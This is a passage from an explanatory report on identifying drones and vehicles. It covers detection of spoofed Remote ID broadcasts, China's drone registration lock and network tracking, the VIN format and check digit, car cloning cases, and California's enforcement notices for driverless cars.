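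A matching value proves less, because any point twice as far from receiver 2 as from receiver 1 gives the same 6-decibel difference, and on a map those points form a circle. The rate at which the signal fades with distance is also uncertain. With n = 2.34, the value Dickerson and colleagues used, the expected difference is 7 decibels rather than 6. More receivers narrow down the possible locations.

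Noise is the bigger problem, because obstacles along the signal's path make each reading vary. The paper assumes a standard deviation of 3.4 decibels for each reading. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of about 4.8 decibels, so a single 6-decibel difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Averaging 20 messages would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.1 decibels if the errors are independent. On a real street they may not be, because the same building can block one message after another.

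Dickerson and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. They placed six receivers in a ring with a radius of 600 metres and had a drone fly past at a height of 90 metres, sending 20 messages with a position 200 metres from its true one. With the false-alarm rate set at one in 1,000, their test caught the false position 67 per cent of the time. A slower method that searches for the best-fitting position caught it 70 per cent of the time. They calculate that no test could do better than 85 per cent without knowing the transmit power and the fading rate. An older approach estimates where the drone is and raises an alarm if the estimate is too far from the claimed position. It caught the false position only 1 per cent of the time, even when allowed a false-alarm rate of one in 100, because noise alone could shift its estimate by about two kilometres.

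At these rates, an alarm justifies a closer look but not an accusation. If one flight in 1,000 broadcast a position that was 200 metres off, and the receivers checked each flight once, only about four in ten alarms would be correct.

The number of messages needed grows with the square of the noise, so going from 3.4 to 4 decibels takes 1.38 times as many messages, and doubling the noise takes four times as many. With 20 messages, some false positions in the simulated layout would get past any test of this kind. Dickerson and colleagues calculate that if the Remote ID message stated the transmit power, the worst-case evidence in that layout would be nine times stronger. They also advise putting receivers about as far from the protected site as the drone is likely to be, since a wider ring doesn't help.

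Card and colleagues suggest a cruder check for the more implausible positions. A broadcast travels only about a kilometre, so a message is suspicious if it gives a position far from the receiver that picked it up.

### Following the drone's movement

A fixed site such as an airport can use more equipment than a phone contains. *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check designed for a base station with 64 antennas. The antennas measure the direction of the signal, and its strength gives a rough distance. The Doppler shift, a change in frequency caused by movement, gives a rough speed.

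The system then predicts where the drone should be in two ways. A Kalman filter carries the last known movement forward and corrects it with the new measurements. A neural network trained on earlier flight paths is better at predicting sharp manoeuvres. The system combines the two predictions, giving more weight to whichever method has been more accurate, and compares the result with the position in the message. It also rejects a message if the flight path crosses a no-fly zone, or if the signal seems to come from a different number of antennas than the claimed drone model has.

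Li and colleagues tested the system on two simulated flights, one along a smooth curve and one that ended in a climbing spiral. Simulated intruders replayed genuine messages, and the combined system told true broadcasts from false ones better than methods that used a single signal feature. A further test used radio recordings of real drones in a city, with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth interference, but it included no intruders and measured only how well the system tracked the drones. The work is therefore good evidence that the system can track drones, but weaker evidence that it can detect false broadcasts outside simulations.

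Other drones also need to know when a broadcast is false. In *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026) simulated delivery drones sharing a square kilometre of city with one aircraft that broadcast a false position. The delivery drones reported the strength of that aircraft's signal to a ground station, which estimated its true position and marked out a zone to avoid. Each drone then planned its own route around the zone.

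They ran each traffic level 30 times with this method and 30 times with drones that believed every broadcast. The table gives the average number of times per run that a delivery drone came within 50 metres of the false broadcaster and the typical error in locating it.

| Delivery drones | Encounters when drones trust broadcasts | Encounters with the new method | Location error |
|---|---|---|---|
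| 4 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 334 m |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 72 m |
| 12 | 1.40 | 0.37 | 57 m |
| 16 | 2.20 | 0.23 | 64 m |

The method helped in busy airspace, where more drones were listening. The calculation needs at least four listening drones, but in practice four gave a very poor position estimate. Avoiding the false broadcaster did not make the delivery drones safer from one another, and their encounters with each other rose slightly with 8 and 12 drones.

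Webb and colleagues' experiment did not test how reliably drones would detect a false broadcast, which is the hardest step. They set the alarm to go off five seconds into every run, so the results show only what drones could do after detection. The simulation also left out lost messages and signals reflected from buildings, both of which would make the location estimate less accurate.

Both groups prefer physical checks partly because they think authentication conflicts with a broadcast that everyone can read. That objection applies to encryption, but a signature is sent alongside the message and leaves it readable. The better objections are that signatures take up space and that somebody has to run the registries.

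### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the transmitter holds a particular key. If the registry is accurate, the key leads to an owner, who may not be the person flying. In TBRD the pilot's phone acts as a physical token, so anyone able to use both the phone and the drone could send valid messages in the owner's name. Wiethuechter and colleagues call the truth of a signed message "a separate question" that their protocol cannot address, and they leave observers to compare the message with what can be seen or measured.

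Authentication would still help an innocent owner, because nobody could make that owner's drone appear to be at a stadium just by copying its number. It would help less in finding someone who wants to stay hidden. ASTM's standard explicitly does not cover drones that do not participate in Remote ID or operators who deliberately evade it.

To find a drone that isn't broadcasting, the police need radar, cameras or equipment that picks up other radio signals, such as those between the drone and its controller. Before the work on signal strength, Guvenc, one of Dickerson's co-authors, helped develop a system that combines Remote ID with radar and radio sensing. A drone that shows up on radar without a matching broadcast deserves attention, unless it is one of the small recreational models that need not transmit. Radar can show officers which drone to follow, but to learn whose it is they would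 have to find the pilot or recover the drone, as investigators did after the play-off game and the helicopter collision.

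## China's drone rules: no registration, no flight

Since 1 May 2026, China has required manufacturers to build new drones so that they can't fly until the owner has registered them under a real name. In flight, a new drone must continuously report its identity and position, and the pilot must not be able to switch this off.

The duty to register predates the lock. It was introduced by the *Regulations on Real-name Registration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) from the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the aviation regulator. Since January 2024 it has been based on 国务院's *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (2023), the interim drone regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Illegal flights continued, which Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025) attributes to low public awareness, cumbersome approvals and easily available tools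 for altering drones.

Three mandatory national standards now turn the duty into a technical condition of flight:

- GB 46761-2025, in force since 1 May 2026, keeps a drone inoperable before activation and after deactivation, and ties activation to registration.
- GB 46750-2025, in force since the same day, requires broadcast and network identification at once.
- GB 46860-2025 gives each drone a 20-character code from 1 January 2027.

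The code identifies an individual drone, the register links that drone to a person, and the messages show where it is flying. Until the code is available, manufacturers' own serial numbers identify the drones.

DJI, the largest Chinese manufacturer, had a takeoff lock before the standard required one. Its *China Compliance Sample* (2024), a page for software developers, explains that an aircraft bought and activated since January 2024 can't take off normally unless it holds its registration data. The standard extends this requirement to every manufacturer.

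### From purchase to first flight

The buyer registers on CAAC's online platform, known as UOM, giving proof of identity, the drone's model and serial number, and its intended use. SAMR's *Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025), the text of the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets out the steps:

1. The owner registers the drone on the platform.
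2. The owner starts activation on the drone's own system.
3. The drone contacts the manufacturer's server, which asks the platform for the drone's registration status.
4. The platform replies "normal", "canceled" or "no record".
5. The manufacturer's server activates the drone only if the reply is "normal".

The standard also allows a drone to query the platform directly, so owners could presumably still activate one after its manufacturer had gone out of business.

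The lock shifts much of the work of compliance from the pilot to the manufacturer's software. An American owner can fly without registering, and someone then has to notice the flight, whereas a new Chinese drone that isn't registered fails the check before its first flight. Regulators also have far fewer parties to supervise, since China has a little over 150 compliant domestic manufacturers but more than three million registered drones.

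Small manufacturers may struggle with the cost. Cheng reports in *China's tighter drone rules usher in industry adjustment period* that identification hardware and registration locks could push makers of cheap drones out of the market, while many DJI models already had remote identification. Having fewer manufacturers might make the rules easier to enforce, but even more of the system would depend on DJI's software.

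A flight can still be illegal after the drone passes the check. Pilots need permission to fly above 120 metres or in other controlled airspace. In Hunan province they must also register on a police platform, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Tightens Drone Airspace Enforcement* (2026). Activation checks only the national register, so a drone can unlock even if its owner has not registered on the Hunan platform.

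### In flight

China described the identification system in ICAO's *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China* (2026), a paper it presented in July to a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The number of registered drones in China rose from about 2.17 million in 2024 to 3.28 million in 2025. Flying time grew faster, from some 26 million hours, according to 曹 (2025) in *民航局发布两项无人机强制性国家标准*, to more than 45.3 million.

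Each message gives the drone's identity, position and speed and the location of its controller. The drone broadcasts it in a single packet by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth 5, without encryption, so that ordinary phones can receive it. China uses its own data format, so an app written for American or European drones probably can't read it. A fixed receiver about the size of a small shoebox can pick up the signal from more than three kilometres away in good conditions.

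The same information also goes over the internet, whereas the United States kept only the broadcast. The standard allows the drone, its controller or a cloud service to send it. In March 2026 CAAC narrowed this to require the drone to send the data directly to UOM, according to LexisNexis' *CAAC Requires Newly Manufactured Drones to Be Equipped with Operational Identification Transmission* (2026). The Qilu Evening News (齐鲁晚报, 2025) had earlier described manufacturers' servers passing the data on.

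If the identification system fails before take-off, the drone must be unable to take off. If the system fails in flight, the drone must hover, return or land automatically, whereas the American rule leaves landing to the pilot. The drone also stores at least 120 hours of identification data, which the owner can't delete. Investigators who recover a drone could see where it had been, even if it had flown beyond mobile coverage.

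The regulations exempt only micro drones from reporting to the platform. A micro drone weighs less than 250 grams empty and flies no higher than 50 metres and no faster than 40 kilometres an hour. Owners must still register these drones, and the drones must still broadcast. Under China's rules, the owner of the 249-gram drone in the Los Angeles collision would have had to register it.

### Resale, loss and scrapping

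An owner must cancel a drone's registration when it is lost, retired, scrapped, sold or given away (王, 孟 and colleagues, 2023, *民用无人机监管系列（二）*, a law firm's commentary). Deactivation makes the drone inoperable, and the next owner has to register and activate it again. A thief, or a buyer who wants to stay anonymous, should then have a drone that won't fly.

The lock checks whether a drone has a valid registration, so if a seller hands over an active drone without cancelling its registration, the buyer can fly it under the seller's name. Sellers have good reason to cancel, since the police will go to the registered owner first, but people who sell to a friend may not think of it.

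Repairs can also break the link by changing a drone's code. A 2023 draft rule from the industry ministry, *民用无人驾驶航空器生产管理若干规定（征求意见稿）*, would give manufacturers seven working days to report the change.

### Deadlines and fines

Drones already in use have several years to catch up.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | New drones need registration before activation, and must broadcast and report over the network |
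| 1 January 2027 | The 20-character code standard takes effect |
| 1 May 2027 | Owners of older drones must have completed registration |
| 1 May 2029 | All drones covered by the identification standard must comply fully |
| 1 January 2030 | Drones sold before the code standard took effect must meet it |

Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025) is the source for the 2027 registration deadline and reports a 12-month grace period. Sixth Tone reports that manufacturers have the same 12 months to fit older models with identification modules, but China's paper to ICAO gives the final date as three years after the standard took effect.

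Fines for owners are low. Flying an unregistered drone carries a fine of up to 200 yuan (about $28), or 2,000 to 20,000 yuan in serious cases. Unauthorised flight in controlled airspace carries a fine of up to 500 yuan. In serious cases the fine is 1,000 to 10,000 yuan and the police confiscate the drone. A manufacturer that leaves off the product code is fined 30,000 to 300,000 yuan and forfeits its unlawful income. A revised public security law is a stronger deterrent for pilots. Since January 2026 it has allowed the police to detain them for five to ten days for more serious airspace violations.

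### Drones and pilots the lock misses

Older drones are the largest gap. Their owners can attach a module weighing less than 35 grams, but according to China's paper, it provides only some of the required functions for now. The module probably can't stop the motors, so an owner could leave it at home and still fly. The regulations require approval before each flight of a drone made before 2024 that can't report automatically, but this also relies on the pilot to ask.

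Caixin found that buyers could also activate some earlier consumer drones with only a mobile number. A phone number may lead to a person, but the manufacturer held it, and the state register might have had no record of the owner. The new check closes this gap for new drones, and the 2027 deadline is meant to close it for the rest.

A home-built drone's code combines a number for the individual builder with a serial number, while a factory-built drone's code combines the manufacturer's name, the model and a serial number, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Both codes have 20 characters. The standard treats the builder as a producer who must file the code. But the builder also chooses the software, and no manufacturer's server can stop an unregistered home-built drone from flying.

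A builder can also stay outside the scheme legally by making a model aircraft, which can't hold its height or position automatically and is exempt from the activation and code standards. The category includes aircraft of up to 25 kilograms that a pilot flies by hand through a video link. Such aircraft may normally fly only at designated sites, a rule similar to the American one for drones without Remote ID. The toy exemption covers only camera-free aircraft under 250 grams that stay below 30 metres.

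China's drone register names the owner, or someone the owner has authorised to register in their own name. That person may not be the one flying, for example when the drone is borrowed. Xinhua's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025) reports the regulator's view that the standards establish who may fly and "who is flying", but they establish the second only in part. Shanghai, which had about 220,000 registered drones at the end of 2025, has stricter rules. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026), users as well as owners must register, and businesses that lend or rent out drones must tell customers their legal duties.

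### Illegal flights since May 2026

The government has published no figures that would show whether the lock has reduced illegal flying, but individual cases show that it continues. 覃 (2026), in *深圳公安连查多起无人机违规飞行，全链条重拳整治“黑飞”*, a report in Southern Metropolis Daily, describes several in Shenzhen. In July, two months after the lock took effect, a man named Liao repeatedly flew an unregistered drone, once as high as 300 metres. The police detained him for five days, fined him 1,000 yuan and took the drone. It is unclear whether the drone was an old model or an altered one.

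Another Shenzhen suspect, Hu, had cracked the flight-control software of 15 drones, or paid others to do it, and sold the drones without their height and no-fly limits. The police treated this as a crime. There is no evidence that Hu also disabled identification, but the case shows the weakness of enforcing rules through software, because one skilled person can remove the controls for many customers.

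Nothing suggests that the registration lock would have stopped most of the other pilots. In June, an estate agent flew a drone near Shenzhen's airport to photograph a property. The airport called the police, who searched the neighbourhood and found him. Another man twice flew into a no-fly zone and posted the footage online. In Hunan in November, a surveyor hired to measure a mountain flew to 500 metres and paid a 3,000-yuan fine. The reports do not credit network identification with finding any of these pilots, although Shenzhen's police say they trace take-off points and pilots.

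A senior official at the Ministry of Public Security said on 24 July that a six-month campaign begun in December 2025 had effectively curbed flights that disrupt aviation, according to the Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) report *公安部：严打无人机“黑飞”乱象，推动“一登二查三申请”合规飞行* (2026). The official gave no numbers. Most of the campaign took place before the lock existed, so any improvement may be due more to policing and the threat of detention than to the lock.

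City bans make the effect even harder to isolate. Wei (2026), in *Did the Ukraine war spark China's ban on most civilian drone flights*, found that nearly 20 of China's biggest cities had banned civilian flights in their central areas, some without announcing it. If illegal flights fall in those cities, the reason may be that fewer people dare to fly drones.

### The case for central tracking, and against it

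A central record helps when nobody recorded the drone's broadcast, as in the Los Angeles collision. If the drone was reporting to the central system, investigators can look up which drones were near the aircraft and match each to a registered owner.

Having drones report to a platform as well as broadcast also makes false broadcasts easier to detect. China's paper mentions no digital signature, so someone could presumably still copy a drone's identity, but the platform might show the real drone in another city or show no flight. This check needs no cryptography on the drone, though it works only if officers compare the broadcast with the platform's record and the real drone has a connection.

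The objection to this system is that it gives the state a record of where named people were, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The American court that upheld Remote ID relied partly on the lack of any central record, whereas China's system is designed to create one. Drones in China must also broadcast identification, so pilots are visible to neighbours as well as to the government. Under the State Council's regulations, air traffic bodies, including military ones, share drone data with the police, the aviation regulator and the industry ministry. The regulations order these agencies to keep the data secure and provide for disciplining officials who abuse their powers, but they do not limit how long the agencies keep flight data or require a court's permission to search it.

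Other proposals would require more data. A draft association standard, HZAS (2026), would have manufacturers report within five seconds each time a pilot connects to a drone, takes off, lands or disconnects. It encourages telecom companies to check those reports by deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic. Such standards are voluntary, and this one may never take effect. Shenzhen's app for filing flights already keeps its records permanently.

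Security is a serious reason to collect this information. Wei links the tighter rules to Ukraine's drone attacks deep inside Russia, and a former air force officer told Wei that they had created a sense of urgency in China. But the same argument supports tracking almost anything that moves, and a system meant to guard against attacks will mostly record hobbyists and surveyors. Short retention periods and independent approval for searches would keep the records largely useful to investigators while intruding less on everyone else.

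Beijing's rules show how registration can work against people who comply. From 1 May, existing owners there had to register under their real names and could then keep their drones under strict conditions. ABC News' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city* (2026) reports that in September the city announced a ban on possession from 15 November. Owners could sell their drones to the city, scrap them for a small subsidy or send them elsewhere. By then the authorities would have had a list of the owners who had registered. This gives owners in other cities a reason to hesitate over registering old drones before May 2027.

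## Vehicle identification numbers

Governments have registered cars for more than a century, but drones for only a few years. Since 1981 every new road vehicle sold in the United States has also needed a 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN). Separate records link this number to the vehicle's maker, owner and insurer. The VIN is the closest established equivalent of what drone and robot regulators want, but criminals evade it by giving a stolen car the number of a legitimate one.

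### What the 17 characters mean

Part 565 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the American VIN format. It largely follows ISO 3779 (ISO, 2009), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization last confirmed in 2024. A VIN uses digits and capital letters, but not I, O or Q, which look too much like 1 and 0. The table decodes an invented example, 1M8GDM9AXKP042788.

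| Position | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1M8 | Maker and type of vehicle (the 1 stands for the United States) |
| 4–8 | GDM9A | Vehicle attributes |
| 9 | X | Check digit |
| 10 | K | Model year |
| 11 | P | Plant |
| 12–17 | 042788 | Serial number |

A passenger car's vehicle identification number encodes its make, line, series, body type, engine type and restraints, such as seat belts and airbags, according to the eCFR's *Content requirements*. Each maker chooses its own codes and must normally send the key to them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, at least 60 days before the first sale, so that state registration offices can read the numbers when buyers register their cars.

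The model year code repeats every 30 years, so K can mean 1989 or 2019. On a car or light truck, the seventh character shows which year is meant. A digit, as in the example, means 1980 to 2009, and a letter means 2010 to 2039.

SAE International, an engineering body, assigns American maker codes under a contract with NHTSA. Elsewhere, national bodies assign codes to makers with headquarters in their country, and SAE maintains the world list, according to a companion standard, ISO 3780 (ISO, 2009). A maker's code can't go to another company until at least 30 years after its last use. Under American rules, two vehicles made within 60 years of each other can't have the same VIN.

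### The check digit

The ninth character lets a clerk or a computer check whether someone has copied the other 16 correctly. Each letter has a fixed numerical value, such as 4 for M and 2 for K, and each position has a weight. The last column of this table shows each value multiplied by its weight.

| Position | Character | Value × weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 × 8 | 8 |
| 2 | M | 4 × 7 | 28 |
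| 3 | 8 | 8 × 6 | 48 |
| 4 | G | 7 × 5 | 35 |
| 5 | D | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| 6 | M | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 × 2 | 18 |
| 8 | A | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| 9 | X | check digit, left out | – |
| 10 | K | 2 × 9 | 18 |
| 11 | P | 7 × 8 | 56 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 × 7 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 4 × 6 | 24 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 × 4 | 28 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 × 3 | 24 |
| 17 | 8 | 8 × 2 | 16 |

The products add up to 351. Dividing by 11 gives 31 with a remainder of 10. The remainder has to fit into one character, so X stands for 10 under the rules. This matches the ninth character, which is X.

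If a clerk swaps the 2 and the 7 near the end, the total becomes 356, the remainder becomes 4, and the number fails the check. Because 11 is prime and larger than every weight, replacing any one character with one of a different value changes the remainder. Replacing a character with one of equal value, such as B with K, does not change it, so the check misses that error. About one in eleven random numbers also pass.

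Under the regulation, the check digit's purpose is to verify that a VIN has been transcribed accurately, and it does nothing against fraud. Anyone can calculate a check digit from the published rules, whereas the digital signatures proposed for drones depend on a secret key. A thief who copies a genuine VIN also copies the correct check digit, so the number would pass NHTSA's online tool, which does the same calculation. Europe does not require a check digit.

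### On the car

A car's VIN must be readable from outside through the windscreen, beside the left-hand pillar, so an officer can check it without opening a door. Part 567 of the same regulations also requires the VIN on a certification label, normally on the driver's door or door frame. The maker must rivet or fix the label so that nobody can remove it without destroying or defacing it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

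The label names the company that assembled the vehicle and gives the month and year of manufacture. It also states that the vehicle met federal safety standards on that date. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, so the maker itself certifies this and is responsible for the claim.

One company may build a truck's chassis and another may add the body. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that each company must generally attach its own label, and that later companies take legal responsibility for the components they install. This is a useful precedent for a robot assembled from several companies' products, but Part 567 has no label for a company that supplies only software.

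### Titles, plates and recalls

A VIN contains no name, so finding the owner depends on other records. Tracing usually starts with the number plate, because a witness can read it from across the street. The registration office links the plate to a VIN and a registered owner. The VIN also appears on the title, the document that proves ownership, and on the insurance policy (Claims Journal, *Vehicle Cloning on the Rise*, 2016). Where the law requires periodic inspections, a mechanic can compare the number on the car with the one on the paperwork. Different organisations keep these records, so a forger has to make them all match.

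Makers use the same records to contact owners about recalls. A maker that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, then notify owners and usually repair the fault free of charge. That gives car owners a reason to keep their details up to date, whereas a drone owner gets little in return for registering.

Import rules tie the number to a company that American authorities can reach. A foreign maker must appoint a permanent US resident to receive legal papers before it offers vehicles for import. If it withdraws that agent without naming another, it must stop importing. NHTSA warns that an unregistered company name on a label or import document can delay a vehicle at the port.

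The importer of a single car must keep the VIN that the original maker assigned. When a registered importer, a company authorised to bring foreign-market cars up to American standards, certifies such a car, it adds a plate inside the windscreen. According to J. J. Keller's *Motor vehicles imported into the United States*, the plate reads "SUBSTITUTE FOR U.S. VIN", followed by the original number, so investigators can still look the car up in its country of origin.

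This system took decades to build. American states began registering cars and issuing plates in the early twentieth century. Makers introduced VINs in 1954, but each used its own format. A 1966 law is the basis for recalls, and a 2000 law added regular reports to NHTSA of possible defects. SAE issued its procedure for maker codes in 1973, and the common 17-character format followed in 1981. In 2008, after SAE warned that maker codes might run out, NHTSA's *Vehicle Identification Number Requirements* changed the rules to make the codes last at least another 30 years.

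A government could copy the 17-character format for robots in a few months, but getting insurers, inspectors, dealers and border officers to check the number would take far longer.

### Cloned cars

Avon and Somerset Police's *Consumers warned as police report an increase in cloned vehicles being seized* (2026) describes cloned vehicles as stolen cars that criminals give the identity of a genuine vehicle and then sell privately online. Canadians call this re-VINing. A buyer who looks up the number finds the genuine car's clean history. The police can confiscate the clone, leaving the buyer to repay any loan. If the clone's driver injures someone and drives off, the number leads to the genuine car's owner.

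A simpler fraud copies only the number plate, usually to avoid fines and tolls. People in Britain call both frauds "car cloning", which muddles the figures. Visavadia (2026), in *Drivers forced to pay for crimes committed by other people*, reported a 41 per cent rise in a year, but the article is about copied registration details rather than altered VINs. Jervis (2026), in *Over £2.6 million worth of stolen cars seized*, reported in October that 32 British police forces had seized more than 300 stolen vehicles in raids on workshops that break up stolen cars, but not all of those vehicles were necessarily clones.

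Canada has better figures on theft but also has no reliable count of clones. The *2025 Auto Theft Trend Report* (2026) from the Équité Association, which investigates fraud for insurers, counts 46,999 passenger vehicles stolen in 2025, 18 per cent fewer than in 2024. Police recovered 59 per cent, which leaves about 19,000 missing. Criminals exported some of these, dismantled others and gave others a new identity, but nobody knows in what proportions.

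Équité cites the fall in Alberta's recovery rate for stolen vehicles, from 78 per cent in 2022 to 71 per cent in 2025, as evidence that re-VINing is growing there. It calls Alberta a "feeder province", where criminals register re-VINed cars for the rest of Canada. The falling rate is weak evidence, since thefts in Alberta fell too. On Équité's own numbers, about 2,800 vehicles stolen in 2024 were not recovered, against about 2,600 in 2025. Calgary police could not supply figures on re-VINing and recovery rates when LiveWire Calgary asked for them (*Auto VIN cloning worsening in Alberta despite Calgary's decreasing theft rate*, 2026).

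CARFAX Canada, which sells vehicle history reports and so has a commercial interest in the subject, gives a much larger estimate. It puts the number of potentially fraudulent VINs on Canadian roads at more than 372,000, including about 127,000 cloned vehicles registered in Ontario, according to Auto Remarketing's *VIN cloning*. Équité's totals for 2021 to 2025 add up to about 298,000 thefts, and police recovered many of those cars, so the CARFAX figure must include much older thefts, cars from abroad, or suspicious records that are not clones of stolen cars. It is best read as an upper limit, and nobody has measured the actual number of clones.

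Cloned vehicles often cross a border, because a registration office in one place may have to rely on papers from another. Once one office accepts a false number, the next sees genuine registration papers. *Maserati, Porsche, Harley-Davidson* (Gubern, 2026) describes a ring that sold vehicles stolen elsewhere in Europe to buyers in Spain, using altered chassis numbers (VINs) and stolen blank documents.

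### How clones come to light

Investigators often find clones while looking for something else. In 2020, police in Peel, near Toronto, were investigating an unrelated car theft when they found a suspect driving a re-VINed vehicle. They then noticed that the same clerk at ServiceOntario, the province's registration service, had registered several such vehicles. A court convicted the clerk, who had also bought one. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Ex-ServiceOntario worker convicted for role in auto revinning scheme* (2025), the record for that vehicle's VIN listed more than 35,000 on the odometer and the status "unfit", but the SUV for sale had less than 30,000 and was fit to drive. The court thought the difference should have made anybody suspicious.

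The check digit did not help in that case, but the mismatch in the records did. The mismatch would have been a good safeguard if the person reading the records had been honest. In March 2026 the Ontario Provincial Police opened another investigation, Project TAILWIND, and charged four people, including an employee of a privately run ServiceOntario centre, according to HCAMag's *ServiceOntario worker among 4 charged in alleged Ontario re‑VINing scheme*. These are allegations so far.

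Ontario announced in November 2024 that it would make it an offence to register a vehicle fraudulently (CP24, *Ontario to create new offence aimed at vehicle identification number fraud*, 2024). The new offence may deter some people, but it doesn't help a clerk recognise a false number. Global News reported that Jennifer French, an opposition politician, asked how ServiceOntario's own checks would flag one.

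A better safeguard is to compare records automatically. Ontario and Newfoundland and Labrador now check whether a VIN matches the insurance policyholder. Alberta had no such programme in May 2026, and the Insurance Bureau of Canada said police there lacked the tools to verify stolen or unregistered vehicles at the roadside. Such a check should also reveal two people insuring the same VIN, if insurers share their data. It can't reveal a clone if the genuine car is off the road or in a country that doesn't share records.

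Ukrainian police have found it hard to get from a suspicious VIN to a guilty person. In the first ten months of 2026 they seized 635 cars over allegedly forged or destroyed VINs. Investigators notified suspects in only five cases and sent another five to court, and there were no reported convictions, according to Auto24's *Кількість авто з підробленими VIN-кодами виявилась менше 1% від вилучених* (2026). Some of the owners may be innocent buyers, and rust or repairs may have damaged some of the numbers.

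A car can also have a genuine VIN but be registered under a false identity. In what Équité calls vehicle finance fraud, a criminal uses a stolen or invented identity to borrow money for a car, insures it and often ships it abroad. The car itself would pass every check, but the registered owner would be a victim of identity theft or a person who doesn't exist. Recoveries of such cars at ports in Quebec and Nova Scotia rose from 101 in 2024 to 174 in 2025, which may reflect more fraud or more searching.

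Records also have to track a vehicle until it is destroyed. Alberta police vehicles due for destruction ended up on sale in Canada or abroad, according to Global News' *5 men charged in Alberta auto theft, fraud ring* (2026). The same problem can arise under China's drone rules, which rely on owners to cancel the registration of drones they scrap.

### Software and drivers

The attributes in a VIN are physical and fixed before the car leaves the factory. None of the 17 characters gives a software version, and the VIN stays the same when the car downloads new driving software. Two cars with consecutive serial numbers may be running different versions when one of them crashes. A maker can record the version installed under each VIN in its own database, but Part 565 doesn't require it to. Investigators would need that database or the car's own memory to identify the version. The VIN also doesn't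 show which company wrote the software or where it was written. A separate American rule on connected cars addresses that.

A vehicle identification number doesn't show who was driving. After a hit-and-run, the police can use it to find the registered owner and ask who had the car. The owner often knows, because people generally lend cars to family, friends or employees. If the car was driving itself, the owner may be a company with hundreds of identical vehicles, and California has had to decide whom the police should hold responsible for a traffic violation.

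## California's notices for driverless cars

Until July 2026, police in California who saw a driverless car break a traffic law had nobody to cite. In September 2025 a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, who couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver (Rodriguez, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026).

The officers could see whose car it was, but that was not enough because California attached moving violations (offences in how someone drives) to a person's driving licence. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained this rule to the Los Angeles Times, whose report Officer.com republished as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

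Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, created the Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance, which police issue to the manufacturer in place of a ticket. California counts a company that fits driving technology to another firm's car as a manufacturer, so a notice about a Waymo car goes to Waymo, not the carmaker. The DMV adopted the necessary regulations on 28 April 2026, and police could issue notices from 1 July. A notice carries no fine, so enforcement depends on the DMV, which grants the permits companies need to operate driverless cars and can restrict or withdraw them.

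### From the roadside to the regulator

The officer must confirm on the notice that the autonomous technology was engaged. The notice also lists the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's number plate, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the regulations.

Each company must write a First Responder Interaction Plan for police and fire crews. It covers how to recognise and approach the company's cars, where to find their registration papers and how to reach staff. A driverless car must also be able to display or send its owner's or operator's details to an officer. After a traffic stop, the officer puts the notice with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. An officer who sees a violation but can't stop the car sends the notice to the address in the plan. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*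 says the department added the address for this purpose.

The regulations set these deadlines, including two for emergencies:

| Who | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, if there was no traffic stop | Send the notice to the company and a copy to the DMV | 72 hours after the incident |
| Company | Pass the notice to the DMV | 72 hours after receiving it |
| Company, if the officer marked it for priority review | Pass the notice to the DMV | 24 hours after receiving it |
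| Company | Answer an emergency official's call | 30 seconds |
| Company | Tell its cars to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes after the message |

Officers can ask for priority review when the driving presented a danger or a risk of injury to others. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns manufacturers that they risk their permits if they fail to pass on a notice in time.

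After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to report its own violation, because the officer doesn't have to send the department a copy of the notice. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, found it unclear how police could check that a notice had arrived. A paper notice may also sit in the car for some time before anyone at the company sees it. In November a Waymo drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windscreen, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026). Sending the DMV a copy after every stop would close this gap at little cost.

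The notice doesn't identify the software, but the DMV can demand the software version and the vehicle identification number when it investigates. It can also ask for video, sensor data and the steering and braking commands the system issued.

Sending the notice to the company also avoids some disputes over who was in control. If a remote worker gives the car bad advice and the software acts on it, the company still receives the notice. The rules are less clear when a remote employee takes over and drives. The officer might then be unable to confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged, and the driver could be abroad, since the DMV accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff.

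### Thirty seconds and two minutes

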